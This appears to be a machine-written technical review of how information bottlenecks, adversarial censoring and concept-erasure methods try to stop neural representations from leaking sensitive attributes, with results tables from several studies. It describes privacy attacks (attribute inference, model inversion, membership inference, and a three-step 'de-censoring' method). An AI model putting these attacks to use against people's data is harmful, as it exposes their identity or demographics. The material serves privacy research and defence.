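# Training models to forget sensitive inputs: information bottlenecks, regularisation and the evidence on privacy leakage

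## What it means for a model to forget part of its input

A machine-learning model that makes predictions about people usually receives more information than its task requires. A photograph shows a person's age, race and identity along with whatever the model has to predict, and a message contains clues about its writer. One family of privacy defences adds a penalty to the training objective so that the model discards information about its inputs but keeps what the task needs. Researchers often describe this as making the model forget its input.

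Without such a penalty, a model can keep a lot of information about its input that it was not trained to predict. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small image network to predict gender, using a set of 74,000 photographs of 500 people downloaded from FaceScrub. It was right on 98.77% of the test photographs. They then trained a second network to identify which of the 500 people a photograph showed, using only the output of the first network's last hidden layer. The second network was right 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most common person.

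The input, X, is the photograph. The label, Y, is the answer the model should give, here the person's gender. Each layer of the network turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation, Z. A sensitive attribute, S, is a fact about the person that the task does not require, which in this experiment was identity.

The representation matters for privacy because it sometimes leaves the user's device. In split inference, a phone runs the first layers of a network on a photograph and sends the resulting representation, but not the photograph, to a company's server, which runs the remaining layers. To repeat the experiment, an attacker at the server needs photographs of people whose identities are known and a way to run the phone's part of the network on them. Song and Shmatikov gave their attacker a generous supply of labelled photographs, half as many as in the original training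 set.

Evidence from a second dataset, UTKFace, suggests that the network had not simply used the sensitive attribute as a shortcut to the label. Race and gender are almost uncorrelated in UTKFace, but a person's race could still be inferred from a gender classifier's representations 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for guessing the most common race. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, the accuracy of this inference was almost the same (60.8% to 62.0%, depending on the race). They also found that the early layers of a gender network and a race network compute very similar features. General features of faces are useful for many tasks, and ordinary training doesn't push a network to discard the ones its own task doesn't need.

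### Measuring what a representation holds

The 33.65% is the success rate of one particular attack, and a more skilful attacker might do better. Mutual information measures what a representation holds without reference to any attacker. It starts from entropy, H, which is uncertainty counted in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit, and a choice among 500 equally likely people has about 9. The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A:

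I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

If B is an exact copy of a fair coin A, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two are independent, it is zero. If B agrees with A nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

Each layer of a network takes as input only the output of the layer before it, so the data processing inequality gives I(X;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁), where Z₂ is a later layer than Z₁. Later layers can lose information about the input but cannot add any, and the same is true of information about S. If a layer has completely discarded a fact, nobody can recover it from that layer's output alone, however much computing power they have. But discarding information at a late layer does not remove it from earlier layers, and an attacker who can read those still has access to it. A failed attack also does not show that the information is gone, since it may remain in a form that this attacker could not decode.

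### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the idea of keeping only what matters into an objective. In the form that later work on neural networks commonly uses, training looks for the representation that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges for information about the input, at a price of β per bit. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the label term instead, so in their paper a large β means little forgetting.)

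To illustrate the objective, suppose X consists of two independent fair bits. The task is to report one of them, and the other is private.

| What Z keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Only the task bit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the private bit | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the best representation keeps the task bit and drops the private bit, because keeping the private bit would add a penalty of half a point and no reward. At β = 1.5, the penalty for keeping even the task bit exceeds the reward, so the best representation is empty.

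*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies the case where the input X fully determines the label Y, as it does in most classification datasets. By the data processing inequality, the representation Z cannot hold more information about Y than about X, so the score can never exceed (1 − β) H(Y). A representation that copies the label reaches that ceiling for every β between 0 and 1. In theory, moving β from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing about the best solution, which makes β a poor way to control how much the model forgets. The theorem covers only exact optima, so changing β can still affect a real training run that stops short of one.

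The private bit disappeared in the toy case only because the task did not need it. The objective penalises all information about the input equally and does not refer to S. If the sensitive attribute instead matched the task bit for nine people out of ten, the best representation at β = 0.5 would still be the task bit, and anyone who saw it could guess the attribute with 90% accuracy. In Tishby and colleagues' first example, the relevant information in a picture of a face is the person's name, and a bottleneck with that label would preserve identity as faithfully as it could.

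Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, also argue that limiting information about the input is not enough when the data correlate with a sensitive attribute S. They keep the limit on I(Z;X) and also require I(Z;S) to be exactly zero. An empty representation always meets that requirement, but whether a useful one does depends on the case. Other defences also target S directly. Adversarial censoring, for instance, trains the representation against a second network that is trained to predict S. All of these defences need a list of sensitive attributes in advance, which the plain bottleneck does not. Some other defences limit information about the whole input, as the plain bottleneck does, but replace mutual information with a measure that is easier to compute, such as HSIC, which is based on similarities between examples.

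### Training a network with a bottleneck

The objective is easy to compute by hand for two bits but intractable for photographs, because I(Z;X) depends on how Z is distributed over all the photographs that could occur. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces both terms with bounds that a network can compute as it trains. This version, the variational information bottleneck, has three parts.

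The first is a random encoder. The encoder is the part of the network that turns X into Z. A random encoder computes a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of Z, then draws the coordinate from the bell curve with that mean and spread by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise. Two photographs whose curves overlap become hard to tell apart. An ordinary encoder gives a photograph the same numbers every time, and since those numbers are continuous, tiny differences between them can in principle carry unlimited information. Because the random encoder's noise comes from outside the network, ordinary gradient training can still adjust μ and σ.

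To penalise information, Alemi and colleagues fix a reference distribution r(z), called the prior, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in every coordinate, the same for all inputs. The penalty for an input is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its own curve from the prior, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. For one coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A photograph with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 stands out sharply and has a penalty of 5.5 bits. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.2 bits. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, it is zero, but the photograph is then indistinguishable from every other photograph with those values. The average penalty over all inputs is never smaller than I(Z;X), so a low average penalty establishes that the mutual information is low.

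The label loss is the usual one for classifiers. A decoder network receives the noisy z and gives a probability q(y|z) to each possible label, and the loss is −log q(y|z) for the correct one. Lowering it pushes up a lower bound on I(Z;Y). Training minimises the sum of the two parts, averaged over the examples:

−log q(y|z) + β · KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

where p(z|x) is the encoder's curve for input x.

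On ImageNet, a benchmark of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, Alemi and colleagues reached 80.12% accuracy at β = 0.01 with about 45 bits of information per image. With β = 0, the representation held over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. The unmodified network they started from scored 80.4%, so heavy forgetting lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the representation Z held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

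Forty-five bits is little information for a photograph, but it can still include a lot that is sensitive. Telling 1,000 equally common categories apart takes about 10 bits, and the other 35 would be enough, in principle, to give every person alive about four unique numbers. Alemi and colleagues suggested that the overlapping curves should make it difficult for an outsider to work out which image produced a representation. This is plausible, but they ran no privacy attacks to test it. They also applied their ImageNet bottleneck to features computed by an existing network, whose layers retained as much information about the input as before.

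### Why a low average does not protect each person

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a few people's secrets are fully revealed. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, illustrate this with an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which the secret is 64 random bits. One channel outputs the whole secret when it is a multiple of eight and outputs the number 1 otherwise. Another always outputs the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first channel and 9 for the second, so by this measure the first is slightly safer. But an observer learns the entire secret from the first channel one time in eight, and would still have 55 bits to guess after watching the second.

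Even a tight limit on mutual information can leave an individual exposed. Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat (2024) show in *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy* that a limit of 1 bit or more guarantees an individual nothing, because one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about anybody. A lower limit gives only a weak guarantee. Their formula allows a mechanism that never leaks more than a tenth of a bit, whatever the data, but that, for a person with a given trait, still reveals that trait with certainty about 18% of the time. They conclude that mutual information is useful for analysing a privacy mechanism but unsuitable as the goal when designing one.

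This is a serious objection to bottleneck defences, although not every mechanism that meets the limit exposes individuals as badly as the limit permits. Ngo and colleagues also found that plain Gaussian noise, set to the same mutual information, protected individuals much better than the worst case. The variational bottleneck uses Gaussian noise too, but its encoder sets the amount separately for each input, so an unusual face can get a distant mean and a small spread as long as the average information stays low.

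Differential privacy instead limits the influence of each person's data. A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any set of possible outcomes, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 3,000, which is a much weaker guarantee. The usual way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each example on every training step and then adds noise. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, note that on many tasks, strong guarantees, with ε near 1, require so much noise that the model becomes less accurate. This is the main reason people keep looking for alternatives without a guarantee.

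*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) proved that differential privacy is equivalent to a stricter mutual-information limit, one that holds for each person separately and for any distribution of the data. The tenth-of-a-bit mechanism would satisfy this stricter limit if it were set at a tenth of a bit, so the limit has to be very small to give much protection. For someone who cares only about average risk, an average limit can require less noise than differential privacy. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) found this for the release of simple averages from two small datasets, with both methods set so that the best possible attacker would do equally well at telling whose records were included.

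### Where information escapes

An attacker may see a model's outputs (a label, or a probability for each label), its representations, or its weights (the numbers learned in training). Anyone who downloads a model has the weights and can compute the other two. Four kinds of attack recur in work on these defences.

| Attack | What the attacker wants to learn | What the attacker works from | Whose privacy is at stake |
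|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A sensitive attribute of one input | The output or representation for that input | The person using the model |
| Model inversion | What the inputs of a class or person look like | Outputs or weights, sometimes representations | Mostly people in the training data |
| Membership inference | Whether a given example was in the training data | Usually outputs | People in the training data |
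| Text extraction | Passages of the training text | Text that a language model generates | People who wrote the training text or appear in it |

The FaceScrub experiment tested attribute inference. In model inversion, according to *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker typically starts from an artificial image and adjusts it until the model confidently assigns it to the target person. An image generator trained on public photographs of faces keeps the result realistic. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which adjustment helps most, while one who sees only its outputs has to find it by repeated queries. Text extraction also uses queries, with the attacker prompting a language model until it reproduces something it memorised.

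Membership inference works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their own training data. The attacker computes a score from the model's error on an example and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold. Averages can mislead here too. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset of 50,000 people, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies can exceed the share of non-members wrongly flagged by at most 1 in 50,000. This is nearly perfect privacy by the usual score, even though that person's membership is public.

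A bottleneck limits some of these attacks more directly than others. I(Z;X) measures how much information the representation keeps about an input passing through the model, so penalising it directly limits what the representation can reveal about the person using the model. Information about people in the training data is stored in the weights, which the penalty does not measure. The penalty may plausibly protect them too, because a network that ignores the fine detail of faces has less detail to store, and its outputs then give a model inversion attacker less information to guide the attack. Only experiments can establish whether networks behave this way.

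Many of the same experiments also report adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when someone changes its inputs slightly to mislead it. A representation that ignores small details should also ignore small tampering. Alemi and colleagues tried to alter 30 photographs so that their ImageNet model with a bottleneck would label them as soccer balls, and failed on 13 of them. The same attack always worked on the models without a bottleneck, with hardly noticeable changes. The changes used against the bottleneck model were about three to seven times as large on average, and a person could see them in many of the photographs. A model can resist tampering and still reveal who is in the picture, so robustness does not establish privacy.

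Forgetting during training also differs from machine unlearning. Unlearning starts from a finished model and a list of training examples to remove, perhaps because someone has asked a company to delete their data, and tries to produce the model that training without those examples would have given. Forgetting during training applies to every input and doesn't single out anyone's records. A company that has trained its model with a bottleneck may therefore still receive unlearning requests.

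## Removing race, gender and age from a tweet classifier

In adversarial censoring, the encoder trains alongside an adversary, a second network that learns to guess the sensitive attribute from the representation. Training rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. Their motive was fairness, because a hiring or credit system that reads text can pick up an applicant's race or gender from the wording, but they measured attribute inference. After training, they also attacked the finished representation with a new network, a check that earlier work had often skipped.

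### Training against an adversary

The encoder reads a tweet X and produces a representation Z of 300 numbers. A classifier predicts the label Y from Z, and the adversary predicts the sensitive attribute S from the same Z. If L_Y is the classifier's loss and L_S is the adversary's, the two sides minimise different quantities:

- the adversary minimises L_S
- the encoder and classifier minimise L_Y − λ L_S

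The number λ sets how much censoring counts relative to the task.

A gradient reversal layer lets the encoder and the adversary train in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the layer to learn image features that did not reveal which of two datasets a picture came from. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights. It leaves Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

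One training step on a tweet whose author belongs to group 1 shows what this does to a single coordinate z of the representation. In the forward pass, the encoder computes z = 0.42. If the adversary uses only this coordinate and gives it a weight of 2, its probability for group 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−0.84)), or about 0.70, and its loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36.

In the backward pass, the gradient of that loss with respect to z is (0.70 − 1) × 2 = −0.6, so raising z would help the adversary. The adversary updates its own weight using the unreversed gradient and gets slightly better at guessing. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns −0.6 into +0.6 before it reaches the encoder. If the classifier's gradient for the same coordinate is −0.2, the encoder receives a total of +0.4 and changes its weights to lower z. This raises the adversary's loss and, slightly, the classifier's. With λ = 0.25, the total would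 be −0.05, and the encoder would raise z because the classifier's gradient would be larger than the reversed one.

### The tweets and the fresh attacker

The race experiments used a corpus of tweets that a statistical model had labelled as African-American English or Standard American English, based on the author's location and words. Elazar and Goldberg treated these categories as proxies for race and kept only tweets labelled with more than 80% confidence. The attribute is therefore closer to dialect than to race, and it is unusually easy to infer from text. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), they used tweets by 436 people whose profiles other researchers had annotated by hand.

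One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg first deleted the emojis and mentions from the text. They also balanced the data so that a random guess at any label or attribute was right half the time, and knowing the label did not help predict the author's group. Each corpus had about 160,000 training tweets.

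Even so, the sentiment classifier's representation held information about race. Without a defence, an attacker predicted race from it with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a network trained only to predict race from the tweets. With censoring, the training adversary's accuracy dropped to around chance and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, so by that measure censoring had removed race from the representation.

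Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets for training and testing, but it reached 56.0%. On a set of 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, which is closer to what a real attacker would face, it reached 59.7%.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, undefended | Task accuracy, censored | Fresh attacker, undefended | Fresh attacker, censored |
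|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Censoring reduced leakage for all four pairs, though by very different amounts, and lowered task accuracy by at most 2.7 points. For sentiment and race, it removed about three-fifths of the attacker's advantage over chance. For gender, it removed about a sixth, or 1.6 points. Elazar and Goldberg don't report how much these figures vary over repeated runs. The training adversary's accuracy ended within about four points of 50% in every case, so it couldn't be used to tell which attributes were still leaking.

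### Why the training adversary's failure proves little

The encoder is trained against a single adversary, which has to adjust to a representation that changes at every step. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the encoder marks one coordinate +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Once the adversary has learned this code, the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to swap the signs. The adversary is then wrong until it relearns the code, and the encoder swaps the signs again. Averaged over training, the adversary scores about 50%. Yet whenever training stops, a new attacker trained on the frozen representation can predict the group perfectly.

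Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) ran into a related problem in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*. One of their loss terms penalised the encoder whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the correct group. For attributes with two values, the encoder learned representations that made the adversary predict the opposite group. A separately trained network could still recover the attribute, because representations that consistently lead to the wrong answer still distinguish the two groups.

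Mutual information explains this more generally. The best possible guesser has an average loss of H(S|Z), the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known. The information leaked, I(Z;S), is H(S) minus that loss, so raising the loss lowers the leakage. A real adversary has a higher loss than the best guesser, so using its loss instead gives only a lower bound on the leakage. When the adversary is at chance, this bound is about zero, but for a balanced two-group attribute the true leakage could still be as high as 1 bit. The variational bottleneck avoids this problem because its penalty is an upper bound.

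The encoder failed to remove all the information even from the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and the attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. The leakage was therefore not merely a result of the encoder overfitting to its training tweets.

To find out which tweets revealed their author's race, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times, with a new attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them (82%). The average accuracy was 56%, so some people's tweets revealed much more than the average tweet did. Many of these tweets contained dialect spellings or sentence structures, and their words tended to be rarer in the training data. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few training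 updates to lose their association with one group. However, when they combined parts of a censored and an uncensored encoder, most of the leakage came from the part that reads the words in sequence, not the part that represents word meanings.

These attacks may also overstate the danger. *How to keep text private?* (2022), a review of privacy methods for language processing, describes a 2019 study that revisited the age and gender experiments and examined accidental correlations. These are links between text and an attribute that happen to hold in one dataset. An attacker who trains and tests on the same dataset can exploit these links, but they may not help with other people's tweets.

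### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg tried 500 to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and groups of two, three or five adversaries with different random starting weights. They ran these tests on three of the four pairs.

| Task and attribute | Standard adversary | Lowest leakage found | Setting | Task accuracy at that setting |
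|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 56.0% | 54.8% | Five adversaries | 63.8% |
| Mention, gender | 58.5% | 54.1% | Five adversaries | 74.3% |
| Mention, age | 57.3% | 53.2% | λ = 5 | 69.0% |

Most of the gains were modest, and no setting worked best everywhere. None of the larger adversaries improved on the standard one for sentiment and race. For age, the two largest left leakage of 60.2% and 59.8%, slightly more than the 59.4% with no defence. Heavy censoring also made training unstable. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier was only guessing, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Combining the remedies did not help. The training adversary's score is no use for tuning, so a defender can find the best setting only by training a fresh attacker for each candidate.

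Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also trained on a version of the corpus in which race and sentiment were correlated. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that sentiment alone would not reveal race. Leakage without a defence rose to 73.5%. The standard adversary cut it to 60.6%, and five adversaries cut it to 58.6%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. Every larger adversary did worse than the standard one.

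### Attribute removal since 2018

Language models now represent text better, so there is more to remove. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiments with BERT, a pretrained language model. After they trained it further to predict sentiment, an attacker could recover race 81.2% of the time. They then trained the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible rather than wrong, so that the encoder wasn't rewarded for merely reversing the adversary's predictions. Race leakage fell to 58.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. Gender leakage fell from 68.5% to 50.8% without hurting performance on the mention task.

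Those results depended on the attacker. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several earlier methods, including this one, with ten attackers each and kept the highest score. On the tweet data, attackers could still predict race 12 to 13 points above chance after the best of the earlier methods was applied to further-trained BERT. The paper also describes a case in which neural-network attackers scored at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80% on the same representation. The neural networks did as well only after the representation was compressed. A fresh attacker is a much better test than the training adversary, but it can also miss remaining information.

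Recent methods mostly work without an adversary, removing the attribute from a representation after the language model is trained. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the distributions of the two groups' representations. At its strongest setting, accuracy at predicting race on the tweets fell to 54.2%, with task accuracy of 68.6%. At a much weaker setting, race accuracy was 72.9% and task accuracy was 73.9%. Akbari and colleagues minimise HSIC, the similarity-based measure of dependence, in repeated rounds.

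*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also penalises HSIC between Z and S, but adds a decoder that must rebuild the original representation from Z and the tweet author's group. Because the decoder receives the group separately, Z does not need to carry it, while the need to rebuild the representation encourages Z to keep everything else. The paper proves that if reconstruction were perfect and Z were completely independent of S, only the attribute would be removed, although training may not achieve either condition.

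On the balanced mention data, a fresh neural-network attacker recovered race from Simai and colleagues' representation 52.9% of the time. A second kind of attacker managed 56.0%, and a very simple method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours managed 57.3%. A statistical test for remaining dependence on race found none in 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets, whereas it found dependence in all 20 for unmodified BERT. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it found dependence in 13 of the 20 for the new representation. The method therefore leaves some information about race, but much less than BERT had.

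Removing the attribute after training still leaves it in the language model's own layers. To protect privacy in split inference, the user's device would have to remove it before sending anything.

How much accuracy the classifier loses depends heavily on the data. Akbari and colleagues started from DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, and reduced the accuracy of predicting an author's race from its representation to 55%. On balanced data, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group had written 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of how race and the representation are related. However, a correlation between race and sentiment also limits the accuracy any method can reach once race is removed.

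All of these methods require a group label for each training author, which is itself sensitive information. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, tried to do without these labels by training a second network to predict, from the representation alone, whether the main model will classify a tweet correctly. When this is easy to predict, they assume the main model is relying on a shortcut, such as dialect, and give the tweet less weight. With BERT on the sentiment and race tweets, this reduced the gap between the two groups' rates of correct classification from 26.7 to 24.0 points. A version using the group labels reduced it to 12.4, with almost the same accuracy.

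## Censoring attributes with an information bottleneck

Song and Shmatikov use the word overlearning for what their FaceScrub experiment revealed: a model trained for one purpose also learns to recognise attributes that the purpose does not involve. They tried to prevent it in two ways. One was adversarial censoring, which trains the encoder against a network that guesses the attribute. The other extended the information bottleneck with a charge for the sensitive attribute, so that training looks for the representation that maximises

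I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;S)

The first two terms are the plain bottleneck, which rewards information about the label and penalises information about the input in general. The λ term adds a penalty for information about the sensitive attribute, which matters most when the attribute is correlated with the label. Suppose the label is one fair bit and the attribute matches it 90% of the time, so the label carries 0.53 bits of information about the attribute. A representation that keeps only the label scores 1 − β − 0.53λ. At β = 0.5, it scores 0.5 under the plain bottleneck (λ = 0), but once λ exceeds about 0.94 its score is negative and an empty representation, which scores 0, is better.

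### The reconstruction term

Nobody can compute I(Z;S) directly for photographs. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found a way to bound it from above. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so Z's information about S is its total information about X minus the information about X that would still be new to someone who knew S. Written out, this gives

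I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S)

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. H(X|Z,S) is the uncertainty about the input that remains when both the representation and the attribute are known. To estimate it, Moyer and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and S. The decoder's average loss, −log p(x|z,s), is never smaller than H(X|Z,S), so substituting it for H(X|Z,S) in the formula gives an upper bound on the leakage.

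An example in which the input X is three independent fair bits shows why a privacy method can work even though it rewards a network for rebuilding the input. One bit is the label, one is the private attribute S, and one is irrelevant to both, so H(X|S) is 2 bits.

- If Z keeps all three bits, I(Z;S) = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1.
- If Z drops the private bit, the decoder can still rebuild X, because it receives S separately. I(Z;S) = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0.
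- If Z drops the irrelevant bit as well, it holds one bit less about X, but the decoder is now one bit short. I(Z;S) = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

Dropping the private bit is the only change that lowers the λ penalty. The β term removes the irrelevant bit.

The full training objective keeps the label term and the KL penalty from the variational bottleneck, but the KL penalty now has weight β + λ and measures distance from the average of all the encoder's curves instead of a fixed prior. The objective also adds a reconstruction term, λ log p(x|z,s). (Song and Shmatikov print this term with a minus sign, which would reward bad reconstruction and is apparently a misprint.) The model needs S only during training, when the decoder uses it.

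The bound is looser when the decoder is worse. H(X|S) is also unknown for real photographs, so a defender can lower the bound but cannot calculate how many bits still leak. Moyer and colleagues therefore tested their method with newly trained attackers. On census records of 45,222 people, an attacker predicted gender correctly from the representation 77.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% and 88.8% for two earlier methods. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 67.5% of the time, so their method still leaked some information about gender. Its task accuracy was 84.2%, as good as the better of the two earlier methods.

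### Seven datasets

Song and Shmatikov compared the two kinds of censoring on a wider range of data.

| Dataset | Inputs | Task | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Medical records of 55,000 patients | Whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | Age, in nine bands |
| UTKFace | 23,000 photographs of faces | Gender | Race |
| FaceScrub | 74,000 photographs of 500 people | Gender | Identity |
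| Places365 | 73,000 photographs of places | Indoors or outdoors | Which of 365 kinds of place |
| Twitter | 46,000 tweets by 151 people | Author's age | Author's identity |
| Yelp | 39,000 reviews by 137 people | Review score, 1 to 5 | Author's identity |
| PIPA | 60,000 photographs of 2,000 people | Identity | Whether two faces come from the same photograph |

The attacker was a new network with the same architecture as the censoring adversary, trained on the last hidden layer's output. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "guessing" means always predicting the most common value. Song and Shmatikov reported no bottleneck results for the two text datasets.

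| Dataset | Task, uncensored | Attribute, uncensored | Task, adversarial | Attribute, adversarial | Task, bottleneck | Attribute, bottleneck | Attribute, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 84.33 | 32.52 | 80.16 | 32.00 | 82.63 | 26.60 | 16.00 |
| UTKFace | 90.38 | 62.18 | 90.15 | 53.28 | 88.15 | 53.30 | 42.52 |
| FaceScrub | 98.77 | 33.65 | 97.90 | 30.23 | 97.66 | 10.61 | 1.42 |
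| Places365 | 91.41 | 31.03 | 90.84 | 12.56 | 89.82 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| Twitter | 76.22 | 38.46 | 57.97 | 34.27 | – | – | 6.93 |
| Yelp | 57.81 | 33.09 | 56.79 | 27.32 | – | – | 15.88 |
| PIPA | 77.34 | 87.95 | 52.02 | 69.96 | 29.64 | 82.02 | 68.50 |

On Places365, the bottleneck removed about 97% of the attacker's advantage over guessing and lowered task accuracy by 1.6 points. On FaceScrub, it removed about 71% and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while adversarial censoring removed only 11%. The bottleneck removed less on Health (36%) and UTKFace (45%), where accuracy fell by about two points.

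The opposite happened on PIPA. The bottleneck model could name the person in only 29.64% of the photographs, down from 77.34%, yet an attacker could still tell whether two faces came from the same photograph 82.02% of the time. The exact objective does not explain this, because Song and Shmatikov set β to 0.01, so the reward for a bit of information about identity was a hundred times the general penalty on it. The failure must come from the approximations or from training. One plausible explanation is that telling 2,000 people apart depends on fine details, which a noisy encoder blurs first, whereas two faces from one photograph share lighting and colour, which are coarse enough to survive the noise and also help the decoder rebuild the image.

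λ was 0.0001, a hundredth of β. Nearly all the weight on the KL penalty therefore came from the general charge for information about the input, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the attribute term. The successes on Places365 and FaceScrub may owe more to forgetting in general than to the part of the objective that refers to S.

Guessing is also too low a baseline for some of these rows. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, point out that any useful representation must reveal whatever the correct label reveals about an attribute, which they call fundamental leakage. A person's identity determines the gender label in FaceScrub, and the kind of place determines whether a Places365 photograph is indoors, although Song and Shmatikov describe their attributes as statistically unrelated to the labels. Someone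 who knows only the correct two-way label can guess the attribute up to twice as well as someone who knows nothing. On FaceScrub, that means an accuracy of at most 2.84%, far below the 10.61% the attacker reached.

On Places365 it allows up to 2.74%, so the label alone could account for the remaining 2.29%. But the reported baseline of 1.37% is hard to reconcile with 365 categories of 200 photographs each, where guessing would score near 0.3%. If 0.3% is right, a small leak remained.

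### Why stronger penalties often failed

Song and Shmatikov tested whether heavier penalties reduce the leakage that can remain after moderate censoring, using both methods. With a heavier adversarial penalty, task accuracy on FaceScrub and Twitter fell, while inference accuracy fell slightly or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, inference became more accurate. They suggest that the simulated adversary may come to dominate training, making the censoring counterproductive.

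Raising β reduced inference, but some models then failed to learn their task. On Health, UTKFace and FaceScrub, raising λ also stopped the models from learning the task, and the attacker did as well as before.

This can happen because λ, the weight on forgetting the attribute, also multiplies the reconstruction term. In the three-bit example, the decoder is perfect, and the pressure to compress exactly balances the pressure to reconstruct for everything except S. A real decoder reconstructs thousands of pixels badly, so its loss is large. According to Song and Shmatikov, this loss dominates the others at high λ, and the encoder keeps information about the input to reduce it. Giving the decoder S helps less than the theory assumes. For example, a race label does not specify the skin tone in a particular photograph, and the encoder can pass on the tone itself more easily than only the part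 of it that race does not predict.

### De-censoring

Song and Shmatikov also built an attack, which they call de-censoring, for censored representations. Like the ordinary attack, it requires only labelled examples and a way to run the encoder on them.

1. The attacker trains a separate network to predict the sensitive attribute from the labelled examples. Its internal representation is uncensored and well suited to the attribute.
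2. For each example, the attacker computes both the censored representation and the uncensored one, and trains a small network to convert the former into the latter.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the converted representations, then applies the conversion and the classifier to a victim's representation.

The data processing inequality implies that the conversion cannot add information about the victim. It can only make the information left in the censored representation easier for a classifier to use.

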